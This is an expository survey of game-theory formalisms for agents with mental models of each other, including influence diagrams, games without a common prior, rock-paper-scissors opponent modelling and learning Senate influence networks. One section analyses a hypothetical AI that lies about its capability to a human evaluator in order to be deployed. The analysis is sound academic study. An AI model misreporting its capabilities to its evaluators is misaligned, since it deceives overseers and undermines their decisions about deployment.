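3. For each decision, add a decision node for its owner's best response. Its information edges come from the owner's copies of whatever the owner observes.
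4. For each decision and each agent, add a chance node for the action that this agent expects. It has an arrow from the agent's Mod node. For the decision's owner, it also has an arrow from the best response. For anyone else, it has an arrow from the owner's expected action.
5. If an agent's Mod node gives another block positive probability, add an arrow from the owner's expected action in that block.
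6. Give each expected-action node a table that copies the parent selected by the Mod node.

Bob's expectation about stealing has three parents: his Mod node, the automaton in S, and Alice's action in the top-level block. It takes the value of the automaton with probability 0.7 and the value of Alice's action with probability 0.3. One diagram can therefore contain two incompatible views of the same decision, because Bob's payoff depends on this expectation and Alice's depends on what she really does.

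These steps turn a game with two decisions into a diagram with twelve nodes, not counting payoffs: two best responses, four Mod nodes, four expected actions and two automata. Gal and Pfeffer say that the size of the MAID is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. That is a fair limit on the number of nodes, but the tables can grow faster. If Bob thought that Alice might be using any of ten blocks, his expectation about stealing would have eleven parents, and a full table would need 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 rows. Each row copies the parent for one block and ignores those for the other nine, which is another case of context-specific independence. A program can avoid the problem by storing this rule instead of the table.

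### Why agents can't model themselves in a circle

Gal and Pfeffer let blocks refer to each other in any cycle except a *self-loop*, in which the same agent models itself at every step. Suppose that in one block Alice thinks she is using a second block to decide whether to steal, and in the second block she thinks she is using the first. Her action in each block then copies her action in the other, so neither is determined. In the converted MAID, the nodes for these two actions would have arrows to each other, but a MAID can't contain a cycle.

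Two agents who model each other don't usually cause this problem. If Bob and Alice move at the same time, Bob's expectation about Alice leads only to his payoff, which has no outgoing arrows.

Gal and Pfeffer give a proof that the conversion never produces a cycle if the NID has no self-loops. They number the nodes in each block so that every arrow leads to a higher number, then treat these numbers as comparable across blocks. That works if the decisions can follow the same order in every block, but the definition of a NID doesn't require a shared order.

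For example, suppose that in Bob's block he sees Alice's move before making his own. He thinks that Alice is using a different block, in which she sees his move first and models him as using his block. Alice's expected move in Bob's block comes from her block, where it depends on Bob's move. Bob's move in her block comes from his block, where it depends on Alice's. The arrows form a cycle even though neither agent models themselves, so the conversion can fail for agents who disagree about who moves first.

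### What agents should do and what they do

In the first version of NIDs, from 2003, Gal and Pfeffer computed what agents do if they are rational relative to their own model of the world, even when that model is wrong. A year later, their *Reasoning about rationality and beliefs* also allowed agents to depart from what their model recommends. An equilibrium of a NID therefore contains two strategies for each decision in each block: the one the model recommends and the one the agent actually follows.

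The *best-response strategy* $\theta$ is what the agent should do, given its beliefs in that block. The *actually played strategy* $\varphi$ is what it will do. If an agent with decision $D$ in block $K$ observes nothing beforehand, the two are related by

$$\varphi_D^K = P(K)\,\theta_D^K + \sum_{L \neq K} P(L)\,\varphi_D^L$$

where $P$ comes from the agent's Mod node for its own decision. Best responses depend in turn on what the other agents will actually do, so a program has to find both strategies together. It does this by finding a Nash equilibrium of the converted MAID. The decision nodes then give the best-response strategies, and the owners' expected-action nodes give the actually played ones.

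The two strategies were the same in the example with the experts because Alice and Bob, though wrong about each other, each did what was best given their beliefs. The strategies differ when an agent may use some other block for its own decision.

Suppose Alice ignores the experts, but Bob gives in to pressure and pitches out with probability 0.3, and both know this. Mod[Bob, PitchOut] now assigns 0.3 to block P. Alice faces a pitch-out with probability at least 0.3, so staying is worth at least 0.3 to her and stealing at most 0.1. She stays, and Bob's best response is never to pitch out. His actually played strategy is to pitch out with probability 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so he loses 0.3 on average instead of 0.25.

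A weaker tendency would not hurt him. If he gave in with probability 0.2, he could pitch out with probability 1/16 the rest of the time. His total probability of pitching out would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 1/4, the same as in the ordinary equilibrium.

An agent can also plan around its own future mistakes. In another example from Gal and Pfeffer, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Advertising raises the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but it also makes the executives overconfident, and they will believe that the probability is 0.9. Extra production pays off only if sales are high. The expected profits, using the true probabilities, are:

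| | Increase production | Don't increase production |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise | 13 | 23 |
| Don't advertise | 10 | 15 |

(In this table, advertising and increasing production leads to a loss of 120 if sales are low. The loss in the paper is 70, but then the company should increase production after advertising even without the bias, and the example doesn't work.)

A company with no bias would advertise, leave production unchanged and make 23. Once the biased executives have advertised, they will think increasing production is worth 51 and leaving it unchanged is worth 41. They will therefore increase it and make only 13. If they foresee this, they do better not to advertise and make 15. In the NID, an arrow runs from the advertising decision to the company's Mod node for the production decision. The Mod node selects the overconfident block if the company has advertised and the top-level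 block if it hasn't.

Solving a game by working backwards usually assumes that an agent will choose well at the last decision. Here the company has to work back from what it will do at that point, which may differ from what it should do.

### Beliefs that conflict or go round in circles

Agents can also disagree about facts. Suppose Bob thinks Alice's runner is slow, but believes with probability 0.8 that Alice thinks the runner is fast. Gal and Pfeffer represent this with two blocks that have the same graph apart from Bob's Mod node. The runner is slow in the top-level block and fast in the other. Bob's Mod node assigns probability 0.8 to Alice using the block with the fast runner.

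In the top-level block Alice also knows that the runner is slow, so Bob is right about the runner and probably wrong about Alice. If she would always steal with a fast runner, Bob expects a steal with probability at least 0.8. With the simple payoffs above for a slow runner, he pitches out, Alice anticipates this, and her runner stays. (Gal and Pfeffer's solution has Bob not pitching out, but by their own payoffs he should.)

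The beliefs can also be circular. Bob may think that the runner is slow and that Alice thinks the runner is fast, while Alice thinks that Bob believes exactly this, and so on without end. The NID still needs only two blocks. In his block, Bob models Alice as using hers, and in her block, Alice models Bob as using his. This cycle is allowed because the two arrows are labeled with different names.

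### A rock-paper-scissors tournament

Gal and Pfeffer (2003), in *A Language for Opponent Modeling in Repeated Games*, proposed learning a NID's probabilities from an opponent's past moves. They tested the idea on rock-paper-scissors in their 2008 article. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. In the first international programming competition for the game, programs that played this way finished in the middle. The winner, Iocaine Powder, used several models of its opponents, including one in which they were trying to predict its moves.

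The NID starts with a predictor, which uses past moves to estimate what Alice will do next. The simplest block is an automaton in which Alice does what the predictor says. Each of the other blocks responds to the one before. If the predictor says rock, they lead to these moves:

| Block | Whose move | Model of the opponent | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Alice | None | Rock |
| B1 | Bob | Alice uses the automaton | Paper |
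| A1 | Alice | Bob uses B1 | Scissors |
| B2 | Bob | Alice uses A1 | Rock |
| A2 | Alice | Bob uses B2 | Paper |

Alice's three blocks already cover all three moves, so further levels of second-guessing would only repeat them. In the top-level block, Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's blocks and plays a best response. After every round, the program updates these probabilities and the predictor's with a version of expectation-maximisation. This standard method alternates between estimating which block Alice used, which is hidden, and adjusting the probabilities to fit the estimates.

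Gal and Pfeffer tested the program against the top ten entries from the competition. It played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each, scoring 1 point for winning a round, −1 for losing and 0 for a tie. The program used the last four rounds, and the researchers limited its opponents to the last hundred. They also disabled Iocaine Powder's switch to random play when it was losing, because random play would have hidden the reasoning they wanted their program to learn.

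The NID program won every match. Its largest wins were against three programs that predicted a single next move from past patterns and didn't account for the possibility that their opponent might be modelling them. It also beat the programs that tried to double- or triple-guess it. Gal and Pfeffer plot the average margins but don't give the exact figures. The scale ends at 400, which would be about 13 points per hundred rounds.

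Iocaine Powder might have done better with its safeguard on, since random play would have limited its losses. The test also doesn't separate the NID's contribution from that of the rest of the program. When the predictor gives a definite move, Bob effectively learns only how often Alice plays that move, the move that beats it and the move that loses to it. A program could track those three frequencies without modeling Alice's reasoning, but Gal and Pfeffer didn't test such a program. They conclude that their program worked out how deeply its opponents were reasoning, but they report only scores, not the probabilities it learned for each block.

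### Comparison with Bayesian games

Economists usually describe uncertainty about other players with a *Bayesian game*. Each player has a type, which represents everything the player privately knows or believes. The game specifies what each type believes about the other players' types, and a payoff for every combination of types and actions.

Gal and Pfeffer prove that any Bayesian game can be converted into a NID whose size is linear in the size of the game. The NID has one block for each type of each player. In that block, the player's Mod nodes point to the blocks for the other players' types, with the probabilities that this type assigns to them. The other players' decisions in the block have placeholder payoffs, because the blocks for those players' own types model their real reasoning.

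A NID can be converted into a Bayesian game by turning it into a MAID, the MAID into a game tree, and the tree into a normal-form game, which counts as a Bayesian game with one type per player. Each of the last two steps can make the description exponentially larger, though a less crude method might give a smaller result.

A NID can be much smaller than the equivalent Bayesian game, even when the game is simple. Suppose ten players sit in a ring, each with two possible types and two actions. The types are independent, and a player's payoff depends on their own type, their own action and their two neighbours' actions. The full Bayesian game has 10 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 10,485,760 payoffs. The NID needs 20 blocks of eight payoffs, 40 probabilities and 80 placeholder entries, or 280 numbers in total.

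But an ordinary MAID of the same game needs only 170 numbers, with one probability for each player's type and a 16-row payoff table for each player. The saving comes from the MAIDs inside the blocks, which list only the variables that matter, rather than from the separate mental models.

Gal and Pfeffer's stronger argument is that NIDs are clearer than Bayesian games. In a Bayesian game, a poker player's type combines her cards with her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs. In a NID, her cards are observations inside a block, and her opinion about bluffing determines which block she thinks her opponent is using. Similarly, if two types of a baseball manager have different expected payoffs from stealing, the Bayesian game doesn't show whether they want different things or have different beliefs about the runner's speed. In a NID, the speed has its own node, so a reader can see whether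 their beliefs about it differ.

### What does a NID add to a MAID?

Gal and Pfeffer accept that NIDs and MAIDs are equally expressive, since every NID can be converted into a MAID. They argue that the MAID is much harder to understand, and the baseball example supports this, because nothing in its twelve-node MAID distinguishes Alice's real decision from the one Bob imagines. The NID also serves as a plan for building the MAID. In the NID, the analyst can make Bob less worried about the experts by changing one row in a Mod node's table, or give him a new theory about Alice by adding a block.

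In the graph of blocks, an arrow labelled {Bob, Steal} looks the same whether Bob considers the other block almost certain or very unlikely. The arrows also don't show how two blocks differ, so in the example with the runner, a reader has to compare the tables for the runner's speed.

A NID doesn't make equilibria easier to find, because a program still has to solve the converted MAID, but the pattern of blocks often indicates how hard that will be. In the rock-paper-scissors network, each level of guessing depends only on the one below, so Koller and Milch's algorithm can solve the levels one at a time. When two agents model each other in a cycle, their decisions may depend on each other and form a single component, which the algorithm has to solve as a whole.

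Few researchers seem to have used NIDs directly. Gal and Pfeffer's 2008 article has 57 citations in Scopus, according to a university record. They report using models inspired by NIDs to learn how people play negotiation games. *Interactive dynamic influence diagrams*, a formalism for decisions over time, have become a separate line of research. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) describes a version with a similar node that selects a model of another agent, and a table that copies the selected model's action. Zeng and Doshi say that NIDs treat an interaction as a single event, while their own diagrams let an agent revise its beliefs about others as it acts and observes.

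The two formalisms also differ in their solutions. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that a NID gives equilibrium strategies for a group of agents, while an interactive dynamic influence diagram gives a course of action for one agent. More recently, Foxabbott and colleagues also built hierarchies of beliefs out of MAIDs. They describe NIDs as assuming a *common prior*, meaning that agents' beliefs differ only because they have observed different things, although Gal and Pfeffer present the example with the runner as a case without a common prior.

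## What changes when agents disagree about the game itself and share no common prior?

Foxabbott and colleagues say that NIDs assume a common prior, which is a standard assumption in the theory of games with private information. Under this assumption, all the players know a single probability distribution, and each player's beliefs come from updating it on their own observations. Without a common prior, one player can be certain of something false, and the usual ways of predicting behaviour become much less reliable.

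### One prior, several types

In the late 1960s John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games whose players don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose the tram passenger doesn't know what an inspection costs the company. It may cost 1, as before, or 12, which is more than the fine brings in. Harsanyi's method adds a chance event that sets the cost before play begins. Only the company observes the result, but both know the probabilities. The cost is now the company's type, and the passenger is uncertain about one chance event in a larger game that both players know. A MAID can represent this with an extra chance node and an information edge to the company.

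If the two costs are equally likely, the company never inspects when the cost is 12, and inspects with probability 0.4 when the cost is 1. The passenger faces an inspection with probability 0.2, as in the original game, and again buys a ticket with probability 0.9.

Both sides can have types. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bayesian Games*, assume that the players' beliefs result from conditioning a common prior on private signals. Suppose the passenger is a commuter or a tourist, and the common prior is:

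| | Inspection costs 1 | Inspection costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tourist | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A commuter thinks the company's cost is low with probability 2/3, and a tourist thinks so with probability 1/4. A low-cost company thinks the passenger is a commuter with probability 0.8, and a high-cost company thinks so with probability 0.4. Under a common prior, any three of these beliefs determine the fourth. If the high-cost company's probability were 0.5 instead, no common prior would fit all four beliefs.

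Beliefs that we choose freely will almost never fit a common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir for the general result that consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible beliefs. When beliefs are inconsistent, Harsanyi's method fails because the players disagree about the probabilities of the chance event it adds. Antos and Pfeffer, in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, say that a faithful model of a real system sometimes has to drop the common prior, and that finding equilibria then takes even more computation.

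### An AI that misunderstands its evaluation

Foxabbott and colleagues use the example of a human deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows its capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. Its payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

The human is testing honesty and can see the AI's true capability. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for deploying nothing. The AI thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and that they can see only the report. In the game the AI imagines, the human gets 1 for deploying a low-capability system and −5 for deploying a high-capability one.

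In the imagined game, one equilibrium is for the AI to always report low capability and for the human to deploy it if it does. The report then carries no information, but deployment is still worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the human. In the real game, the human deploys the AI only if the report is true, so the AI's plan fails when its capability is high:

| | AI's expected payoff | Human's expected payoff |
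|---|---|---|
| What the AI expects | 1 | 0.4 |
| What happens | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 |
| If the AI always told the truth | 1 | 1 |

These strategies are an equilibrium of neither the real game nor the imagined one. In the real game, the AI could raise its payoff from 0.8 to 1 by telling the truth. In the imagined game, the human can't see the capability, and so can't treat two low reports differently.

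The real game does have a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome, in which the human would also refuse an AI that honestly reported high capability, so the AI gains nothing from honesty. But refusing an honest AI would lower the human's utility by 1, so the human would not carry out this threat. Requiring an equilibrium in every subgame therefore excludes this equilibrium.

### Games that contain beliefs about games

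An *incomplete-information MAID* (II-MAID) consists of a set of agents, a set $\mathbf{S}$ of *subjective MAIDs*, and a member $S^*$ of that set that describes the real situation. Each subjective MAID $S$ contains an ordinary MAID and, for each agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over the set $\mathbf{S}$. This distribution gives agent $i$'s beliefs if $S$ is the real situation.

The evaluation needs only two subjective MAIDs:

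| | Game | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S^H$ (real) | Honesty test, capability visible | $S^H$ | $S^A$ |
| $S^A$ | Capability test, capability hidden | $S^A$ | $S^A$ |

These two rows describe an endless series of beliefs. The human is right about the test and knows that the AI is wrong. The AI thinks that everybody knows the test is a capability test, that everybody knows that everybody knows this, and so on. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of $S^*$.

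The beliefs must satisfy a *coherence condition*:

$$P_i^S(\{S' \in \mathbf{S} : P_i^{S'} = P_i^S\}) = 1$$

This means agents know their own beliefs. An agent may be wrong about the game or about what others think, but its own beliefs are the same in every situation it considers possible.

A common prior would be a distribution $p$ over the subjective MAIDs that satisfies a further condition for every agent $i$ and every $S'$:

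$$p(S') = \sum_{S \in \mathbf{S}} P_i^S(S')\,p(S)$$

The AI is certain of $S^A$ in both rows, so its equation for $S^A$ is $p(S^A) = p(S^H) + p(S^A)$, which makes $p(S^H)$ zero. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the beliefs are inconsistent. A prior that gives $S^A$ probability 1 does satisfy the equation, but it makes the real situation impossible. No common prior can give the real situation a positive probability, because an agent who started from such a prior and learned only true things could never become certain of something false.

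A policy in an II-MAID specifies what an agent does for every combination of observations and available actions in any of the subjective MAIDs. The AI has two such combinations, one for each level of capability. They are the same in both games, so the AI can't tell from its observations which test it is taking. The human has six, of which four combine a capability with a report in the real game and two are reports in the imagined game. The human's policy must cover these last two as well, even though the human is certain they won't arise.

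### Why Nash equilibrium allows almost anything

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to a version of the extensive form in which each agent has beliefs about which game tree is real. The conversion replaces each MAID with a tree and preserves the agents' beliefs and their expected payoffs under those beliefs. An II-MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if it contains finitely many subjective MAIDs, all its variables have finitely many values, and the agents have perfect recall.

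The equilibrium requires each agent to choose well according to its own beliefs, but doesn't require it to expect that others will do the same. Because the human is certain that the test is about honesty, any policy for a capability test counts as optimal for the human, including tossing a coin. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that the AI may therefore expect a coin toss, even though it thinks the human would do better by deploying the AI.

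In the paper's example equilibrium, the AI always reports low capability. But if the AI expects a coin toss whatever it reports, all its policies are worth 0 to it, so telling the truth, always lying and choosing at random are each part of some Nash equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but knowing the equilibria doesn't help predict how this AI will behave.

### How deep does the reasoning go?

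As a remedy, Foxabbott and colleagues limit how many layers of beliefs an agent has. At depth 0, an agent takes the others' policies as fixed and makes the best choice it can. At depth $k$, agents have beliefs about situations of depth $k-1$ or less. Their *recursive best response* algorithm starts at depth 0, computes the best policy there, and replaces the beliefs one layer up with that policy. After $k$ rounds, every agent in the real game has a policy.

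They treat the evaluation as a game of depth 3. At the bottom, the AI thinks that the human expects truthful reports. The solution then has three steps:

1. The human whom the AI imagines deploys it only if it reports low capability.
2. The AI's best response is to always report low capability.
3. The real human anticipates this, sees the true capability, and deploys the AI only if the report is true.

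This gives the expected result, but Foxabbott and colleagues assume the depth and the starting belief. They suggest that truthful reporting might be a default expectation. If the AI thought the human expected every report to be false, the imagined human would deploy it after a report of high capability. The AI would then always report high capability, and the real human would deploy it only in the one case in ten where that was true. The AI's expected payoff would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

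The evaluation is also an easy case for testing the method, because the real human sees everything that matters and doesn't need to predict the AI at all. The tram game is harder. Suppose that the reasoning starts with a passenger who always buys a ticket:

| Level | Player | Best response to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company | Don't inspect |
| 2 | Passenger | Ride free |
| 3 | Company | Inspect |
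| 4 | Passenger | Buy a ticket |

After level 4 the sequence repeats. The passenger rides free or pays depending on whether she reasons to level 2 or level 4. No level produces the equilibrium, in which she buys a ticket with probability 0.9. The replies in Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors network also cycle.

The definition doesn't fix the depth, so it has to come from evidence about the particular agents. Foxabbott and colleagues argue reasonably that real people and AI systems may have only finitely many layers of beliefs, but they don't propose a way to count them. Their claim that the solution respects common knowledge of rationality needs qualifying. In their own example, the AI thinks the human doesn't expect it to maximise its payoff, so the assumption of rationality stops at the bottom layer.

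Sometimes extra layers hardly matter. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) mentions a result by Weinstein and Yildiz that gives a condition under which the effect of each further layer shrinks exponentially. But in the coordinated attack problem, which the paper also mentions, no finite number of layers is enough for two generals who must attack together but can't rely on their messengers.

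*Interactive POMDPs* require the same choice of depth. A POMDP models an agent that acts over time in a world whose state it can't fully observe. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) describes the interactive version, in which an agent at level $l$ has beliefs about the state of the world and about the other agents, whom it models at level $l-1$. It updates these beliefs as it observes more. An agent at level 0 solves an ordinary POMDP. Interactive dynamic influence diagrams use a graph to express the same kind of nested model, and both formalisms produce a plan for one agent.

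In an interactive POMDP, an agent's model of another agent includes the other's rewards and its view of how actions change the world, so one agent can think that another misunderstands the rules. Interactive POMDPs therefore differ less from Foxabbott and colleagues' formalism than they suggest when they say that theirs lets agents disagree about the structure of the game as well as about each other. However, Sonu and colleagues' definition of an interactive POMDP assumes a shared set of states and actions.

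Nested models require a lot of computation. With 27 states of the world and ten other agents, each with five possible models, an agent must track 27 × 5¹⁰, or about 264 million, combinations. If the models are independent given the state, separate tables for the state and each agent's models need only 27 + 10 × 27 × 5 = 1,377 entries. Sonu and colleagues combine this with the counting idea from action-graph games, so police facing a protest consider how many peaceful and disruptive protesters go to each site, not who they are. With some sampling of observations, their program could plan for more than 1,000 agents in about six hours.

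### Players who don't know all the moves

An agent may be wrong about a game because it has never thought of some of the moves. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a company that counts on its customers not knowing they can complain. In their *games with awareness*, one game tree describes reality and others describe what players think the game is. At each point where a player moves, a function specifies which tree that player believes is being played.

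Suppose Nora can stop a game, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to Sam. If she passes, Sam can go left, which gives Nora 2 and himself 3, or right, which gives Nora 0 and himself 2. Sam prefers left, so Nora should pass. But if she thinks that, with probability $p$, Sam doesn't know he can go left, passing is worth $2(1-p)$ to her, and she should stop if $p$ is above 1/2. Both players then get 1, even if Sam does know about the left move.

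Players can also discover moves during the game. Since players can't plan for a discovery they can't imagine, Halpern and Rêgo treat a player before and after the discovery as two different players. A set of strategies is a *generalised Nash equilibrium* if each version of each player plays a best response in the game it believes is being played. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has such an equilibrium.

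They also extend the method to players who suspect there are moves they don't know about. An army may think its enemy has a new weapon but not know what it is. The army's game tree then contains a "virtual" move followed by an estimate of the consequences, much as a chess program evaluates a position when it stops looking further ahead.

The same approach covers games, such as the evaluation game, whose players know all the moves but disagree about payoffs or about who observes what, with no common prior. The human the AI imagines now counts as a separate player and must choose optimally in the capability test. If the AI always reports low capability, that human gets 0.4 by deploying it and 0 by refusing, and so can no longer toss a coin. Truthful reporting isn't part of any equilibrium either, because an AI with high capability would gain by lying to the imagined human.

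Generalised Nash equilibrium therefore removes most of the problem with ordinary Nash equilibrium without assuming any particular depth. Foxabbott and colleagues don't discuss it, but they define a similar concept for trees, *Bayesian equilibrium*. They set that concept aside because it applies before the real situation is determined, a stage that II-MAIDs leave out. Under either concept, the AI might still always report *high* capability if it thinks the human would treat a low report as suspicious.

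### Do NIDs assume a common prior?

Foxabbott and colleagues write that NIDs assume a common prior over types, but Gal and Pfeffer say that NIDs relax this assumption. The definition of a NID supports Gal and Pfeffer. Each block has its own tables for the facts and for what the agents believe about each other, and no rule requires these tables to fit a single prior.

The circular example with the runner shows that the tables needn't fit a common prior. Bob is certain that the runner is slow, Alice is certain that he is fast, and each is right about what the other believes, what the other thinks they believe, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't disagree about the probability of an event if their opinions are common knowledge, so Bob and Alice can't have a common prior.

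The confusion may come from differing definitions of "Bayesian game". Jackson and colleagues include a common prior in theirs. Gal and Pfeffer give each type its own beliefs about the other players' types, and don't require these beliefs to come from a common prior. Their proof that any Bayesian game can become a NID therefore also covers games without one.

Foxabbott and colleagues would be right in a weaker sense. A NID can be converted into one MAID, which has a single probability distribution for any given strategies. But the MAID contains separate copies of the same event for different agents, so they can still disagree about it. Gal and Pfeffer also cite a result by Roger Myerson that turns any finite game with inconsistent beliefs into one with consistent beliefs by changing the payoffs. For example, suppose a player thinks an event has probability 0.5, but the new prior gives it 0.25.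 Tripling his payoffs in that event preserves his choices, because the event and its complement then have equal weight (3 × 0.25 = 0.75), as they did under his own beliefs. The new payoffs then reflect his beliefs as well as his preferences.

Halpern and Rêgo use a similar construction to prove that equilibria exist. They join all the trees into one large game in which chance first picks a tree, and each version of a player gets a payoff only if chance picks the tree that version believes in. The analyst can assign any positive probabilities to the trees without changing the equilibria, so this prior gives no information about what the players agree on.

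In a NID, an agent's beliefs concern how others make particular decisions, whereas in an II-MAID they cover whole situations, including the facts and what everyone else thinks. An agent in a NID may also depart from its own best response. Foxabbott and colleagues acknowledge that an II-MAID, unlike a NID, has no overall graph, so a reader has to find the connections between mental models in the lists of probabilities.

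## Can the structure of a game be learned from how its players behave?

An outside observer usually sees what players do, but not their payoffs or beliefs. Suppose someone records where Ann and Raj spend ten Saturdays. They meet at the beach five times and at the cinema four times, and miss each other once. The obvious guess is that both want to meet, but other payoffs fit the record too:

| Payoffs | Pure equilibria |
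|---|---|
| Ann and Raj each gain 1 from meeting | Both at the beach, both at the cinema |
| Ann gains 1 from meeting, Raj always gets 0 | Both at the beach, both at the cinema |
| Both always get 0 | All four outcomes |

If a game's payoffs are constant, nobody can gain by acting differently, so every outcome is an equilibrium. Such a game fits any record of play perfectly but predicts nothing. Even if constant games are excluded, Ann's payoffs remain uncertain, because doubling them all, or subtracting 1 whenever Raj goes to the beach, wouldn't change her choices. Beliefs add further possibilities, since Raj may go to the beach because he likes it or because he wrongly thinks the cinema is closed.

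Statisticians call this an *identification* problem. To learn a game, the observer needs either more data or an assumption that rules out the constant game.

### When the record includes payoffs

The problem is easier if the observer also knows what each player earned. Suppose Ada earns different amounts in two rounds of the door game, although neither she nor Ben changed colour between them. If the measurements are exact, somebody else must affect her payoff, so the graph is missing an edge.

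*Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Honorio and Ortiz, 2012) compares earlier methods for learning games, most of which use recorded payoffs. One of these, by Duong, Vorobeychik, Singh and Wellman (2009), learns both the graph and the payoffs of a graphical game. It uses branch and bound, a search that skips whole groups of candidates that cannot beat the best one found so far. Duong et al. tested it on games with 2 to 13 players.

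A sparse graph reduces the data needed. In the ring of twenty players, each payoff matrix has eight entries. If everyone chooses at random and the observer knows the graph, seeing all eight entries for one player takes about 22 rounds on average. In the normal form, the observer would have to see more than a million combinations of actions. But players at an equilibrium keep repeating the same few combinations, so the observer never learns what they would earn from the others.

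### Learning from actions alone

Payoffs are often private, so Honorio and Ortiz use only the players' actions. They assume a *linear influence game*, a type of graphical game that Irfan and Ortiz devised to study influence in large networks. Each player chooses +1 or −1, such as a yes or no vote, and player $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i(x) = x_i\Big(\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,x_j - b_i\Big)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is player $j$'s influence on player $i$, and $b_i$ is player $i$'s threshold. Suppose a senator has a threshold of 0 and gives weight 2 to her party leader's vote and −1 to a rival's. If both vote yes, the sum is 1, which is above her threshold, so she votes yes. Each influence takes one number, whereas a full payoff matrix doubles in size with every extra neighbour.

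Honorio and Ortiz rule out the constant game with an assumption about how the record arises. With probability $q$ the players are at a pure equilibrium, and all equilibria are equally likely. Otherwise they are at one of the remaining outcomes, again with equal probability. If the game has $E$ equilibria among $2^n$ outcomes, then

$$P(x) = \begin{cases} q/E & \text{if } x \text{ is an equilibrium} \\ (1-q)/(2^n-E) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

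A game makes the record more probable if most of the observations are among its equilibria and few other outcomes are. With $q = 0.9$, the game in which Ann and Raj both want to meet gives each of the nine meetings probability 0.45 and the miss probability 0.05. The constant game gives every outcome probability 0.25, which makes the whole record about 40 times less probable.

This assumption doesn't help the observer decide whether Raj wants to meet Ann, because the first two games in the table have the same equilibria. Honorio and Ortiz give three larger games with the same difficulty. In each, three players are at equilibrium only when they all choose +1 or all choose −1. But the games have different graphs, and they respond differently if someone forces player 2 to switch:

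| Influences | Effect of forcing player 2 to switch |
|---|---|
| Player 2 copies player 1, and player 3 copies player 2 | Player 3 switches too |
| Players 2 and 3 both copy player 1 | Nobody else switches |
| Every player wants to match both others | Players 1 and 3 become indifferent |

Honorio and Ortiz try to recover a game's equilibria, and among games that fit equally well they prefer those with fewer arrows. They don't claim to find the true graph, which limits what we can conclude about influence from their results. Irfan and Ortiz look for a small set of senators whose votes leave every other senator with only one possible vote. Going only by the list of equilibria, Player 2 alone meets that standard in all three games, but in the second game the other players would ignore it if Player 2 were forced to switch.

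Finding the most probable game exactly means counting equilibria, which is extremely hard in large games. Honorio and Ortiz avoid the count by proving that, under certain assumptions about how the weights arise, equilibria make up a tiny fraction of all outcomes. With 100 players, the expected fraction is below one in a trillion. They can therefore concentrate on making the observed actions equilibria. One of their methods uses logistic regression to predict each player's action from everyone else's. Over $m$ observations, it chooses the weights and threshold that minimise

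$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log\left(1+e^{-u_i(x^{(l)})}\right) + \rho\sum_{j \ne i}|w_{ij}|$$

The first term is smaller when players clearly prefer the actions they took, so the constant game, in which players are indifferent, scores poorly on it. The second term sets weak influences to zero.

In a test with four players and four equilibria, the methods learned from samples of 50 observations. When 90% of the observations were equilibria, every method recovered the equilibria exactly. With noisier data, an exhaustive search for the most probable game *overfitted*, treating chance patterns in the sample as real. Logistic regression came closer to the true probabilities. Honorio and Ortiz also compared their games with Ising models, probability models in which neighbouring variables tend to agree or disagree. Each type of model did better on data generated by a model of the same type.

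### Influence in the US Senate

Honorio and Ortiz then applied their method to votes in the US Senate. In the game they learned for 2007 to 2009, most influences ran between members of the same party, and the Republicans were more tightly connected than the Democrats. Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden and John McCain had few outgoing arrows, and Obama directly influenced only one senator, Russ Feingold. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that the four were busy running for president and that other senior members relayed their influence.

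The models Honorio and Ortiz learned from congressional votes typically had between 100,000 and a million equilibria, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of votes. They are therefore far more specific than the constant game, but their arrows may still be wrong. Two senators who never speak to each other may vote alike because their voters want the same things, and a regression can then produce an arrow between them even though neither influences the other. Honorio and Ortiz acknowledge that voting records can't confirm the individual influences, and that checking them would require controlled experiments.

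### How many observations are enough?

*From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2016) proves that logistic regression can recover a game's exact set of equilibria from observed behavior. If at most $k$ others influence each player, the number of observations needed grows polynomially with $k$ but only logarithmically with the number of players. For a fixed $k$, going from 100 players to 10,000 doubles the number of observations needed.

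The guarantee applies only if every player has a strictly positive payoff at every equilibrium. This excludes the first two games with three players, because player 1 is indifferent and always gets 0. A tiny error in player 1's estimated weights could make an equilibrium disappear. In the third game each player gets 2 at equilibrium if all the weights are 1, so small errors would not make an equilibrium disappear.

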